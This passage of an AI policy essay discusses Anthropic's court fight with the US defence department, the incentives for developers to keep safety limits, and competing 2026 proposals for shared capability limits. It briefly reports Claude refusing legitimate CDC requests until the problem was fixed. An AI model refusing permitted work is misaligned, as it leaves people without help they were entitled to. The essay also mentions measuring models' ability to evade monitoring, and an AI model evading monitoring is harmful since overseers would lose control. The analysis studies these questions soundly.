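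The courts have disagreed about whether the department acted lawfully. On 27 August, the California court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. It found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism, denied it a proper hearing and misused a procurement law. It also found that the department was free to choose another supplier. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation under a broader 2018 law, by two votes to one. The majority held that the law covers what a supplier does to its product, whatever the motive, and that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its opinions. In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson wrote that Congress had not meant the law to cover a contractor that enforces its restrictions honestly and openly.

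On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The designation under the 2018 law remained in force that month, and the case was still open in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely.

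Both sides made arguments about total risk. Anthropic thought that an unreliable model could make grave mistakes in autonomous warfare. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the appeals court's majority accepted that "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" could make military operations fail. Thayer's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026) also stresses the uncertainty when a supplier of critical AI reserves control over lawful military uses.

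How serious that danger is depends on the type of limit. The California court found that Anthropic could not technically enforce its two prohibitions and had no access to Claude once the military had installed it, so the contract terms could not stop the model during an operation. Refusals trained into the model could still stop it. In 2025, Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a US health agency using the ordinary commercial version, until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. The appeals court's majority pointed out that Anthropic shapes each new version through training and that the military can't keep using old ones forever.

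Anthropic kept its limit, though it says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. But the limit applied only to Anthropic's models, and the department could buy others, so its effect on how the military uses AI depends on what other suppliers allow. Scientific American reports that OpenAI first accepted the department's terms and then, after a backlash from the public and its own staff, added limits on surveillance like those Anthropic had wanted.

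### Law, liability and low alignment taxes

If a developer considers only its own interests, it keeps a limit when:

G < q × F

Suppose a party to a limit would gain G by breaking it, and would lose F if someone found out, which has probability q. The expected penalty outweighs the gain only if qF is greater than G. If breaking the limit is worth $100 million and the chance of discovery is 20%, the penalty has to exceed $500 million.

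A law can raise F for every competitor in a country at once. It also lowers G, because a company that follows the rule no longer loses customers to one that ignores it. Amodei wants a US federal law that requires risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators with the same access as employees, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and measures to pace the most advanced AI. States could add stricter rules. A federal law would not bind foreign developers, and governments can weaken limits. Henderson warned that under the majority's reading, whichever supplier replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

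Liability raises F only when harm occurs. Amodei wants to keep it alongside regulation, and Mowshowitz agrees that it isn't enough on its own. One reason is that a company worth $1 trillion that causes $100 trillion of damage can pay for at most 1% of it, so the threat of a lawsuit is far too weak to deter a catastrophe. For ordinary harms, liability can be too strong. A hospital can expect a lawsuit if its AI renews the wrong drug but is much less likely to face one if nobody has time to renew a prescription, which encourages it to restrict the AI even when that raises total risk.

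A low alignment tax reduces G directly. The best recent training methods barely reduce small models' average ability, and developers have little reason to abandon a safety measure that sacrifices so little. This helps the case for alignment training but not for minimal-capability deployment, which gives up useful ability on purpose.

Outside inspection raises q. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it plans to give evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, which evaluates AI models, could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. Readers then have to trust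 METR's judgement, which is a weakness. But if Armstrong and colleagues are right that rivals race harder when they know each other's position, confidential inspection may be safer than full publication.

### The proposals of late 2026

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that the leading developers agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents human control as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit it. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, writes that the limits could loosen as confidence in safety methods grew and as people became more capable. Altman and Brockman would keep some limit even if alignment succeeded, because people might be unable to control something far beyond their understanding.

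Companies that agree to a shared limit need a common way to measure it. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested basing limits partly on pretraining loss, often expressed as perplexity. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text before later training teaches it to solve problems and follow instructions, and a lower loss means better predictions. Each company would promise not to cross a given limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI reached a particular milestone.

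Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomes the idea of shared measures and publishes Anthropic's own loss curve, but sees three drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) summarises them. Loss doesn't capture what a model gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training. Developers can easily game the measure by changing how they train a model or format the test. A limit on loss would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

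The figures for four OpenAI models support the objection about reinforcement learning:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A rule banning models with a loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. Each company also measures loss with its own code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of two companies' curves but not the loss values.

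Pachocki had proposed using loss together with other measurements, so these objections weaken a limit on loss alone much more than they weaken his whole plan. Kaplan recommends combining several measures, including overall ability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. A combination would be harder to game, but it would give companies more to argue about when one measure crosses its limit and the others don't. The proposals so far rely on each company's promise, with no penalty for breaking it.

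### A fixed minimum or limits that loosen

Minimal-capability deployment becomes harder to sustain as the alternatives improve. If the best AI doubles in usefulness every year, then after five years it will be 32 times as useful as today's. The gain from breaking the limit grows every year, so the penalties or the chance of discovery must also grow to deter violations. If the limit instead loosens as developers improve their safeguards, the gap stays smaller and developers have a reason to comply.

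The fixed minimum is safer in another respect. In the risk-compensation model, holding capability at 0.1 lets the chance of catastrophe fall from 4.9% to 1.0% as safety work rises from 2 to 10. A rule that instead allowed as much capability as possible while keeping the chance at 5% would let capability rise from 0.10 to 0.51. The risk would never fall, because developers could use all of their safety gains to increase capability. A regulator could avoid this by requiring the risk to fall at each step.

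Limits that are meant to loosen over time also depend on someone who can tell whether the safeguards work and is free to refuse to loosen them. Metrorail's regulator filled that role, and it could count missed platforms from week to week. Nobody can count catastrophes that way, and a developer that assesses its own safeguards has a large financial interest in finding that they work.

Tightening a limit on AI may be harder than loosening it, because staff lose practice or take other jobs once the limit is loosened. If an accident then shows that the limit was too loose, tightening it may do so much harm that nobody dares to. A regulator that wants to keep the option of tightening would have to require manual practice and spare staff before it loosens the limit, when both look like a waste of money.
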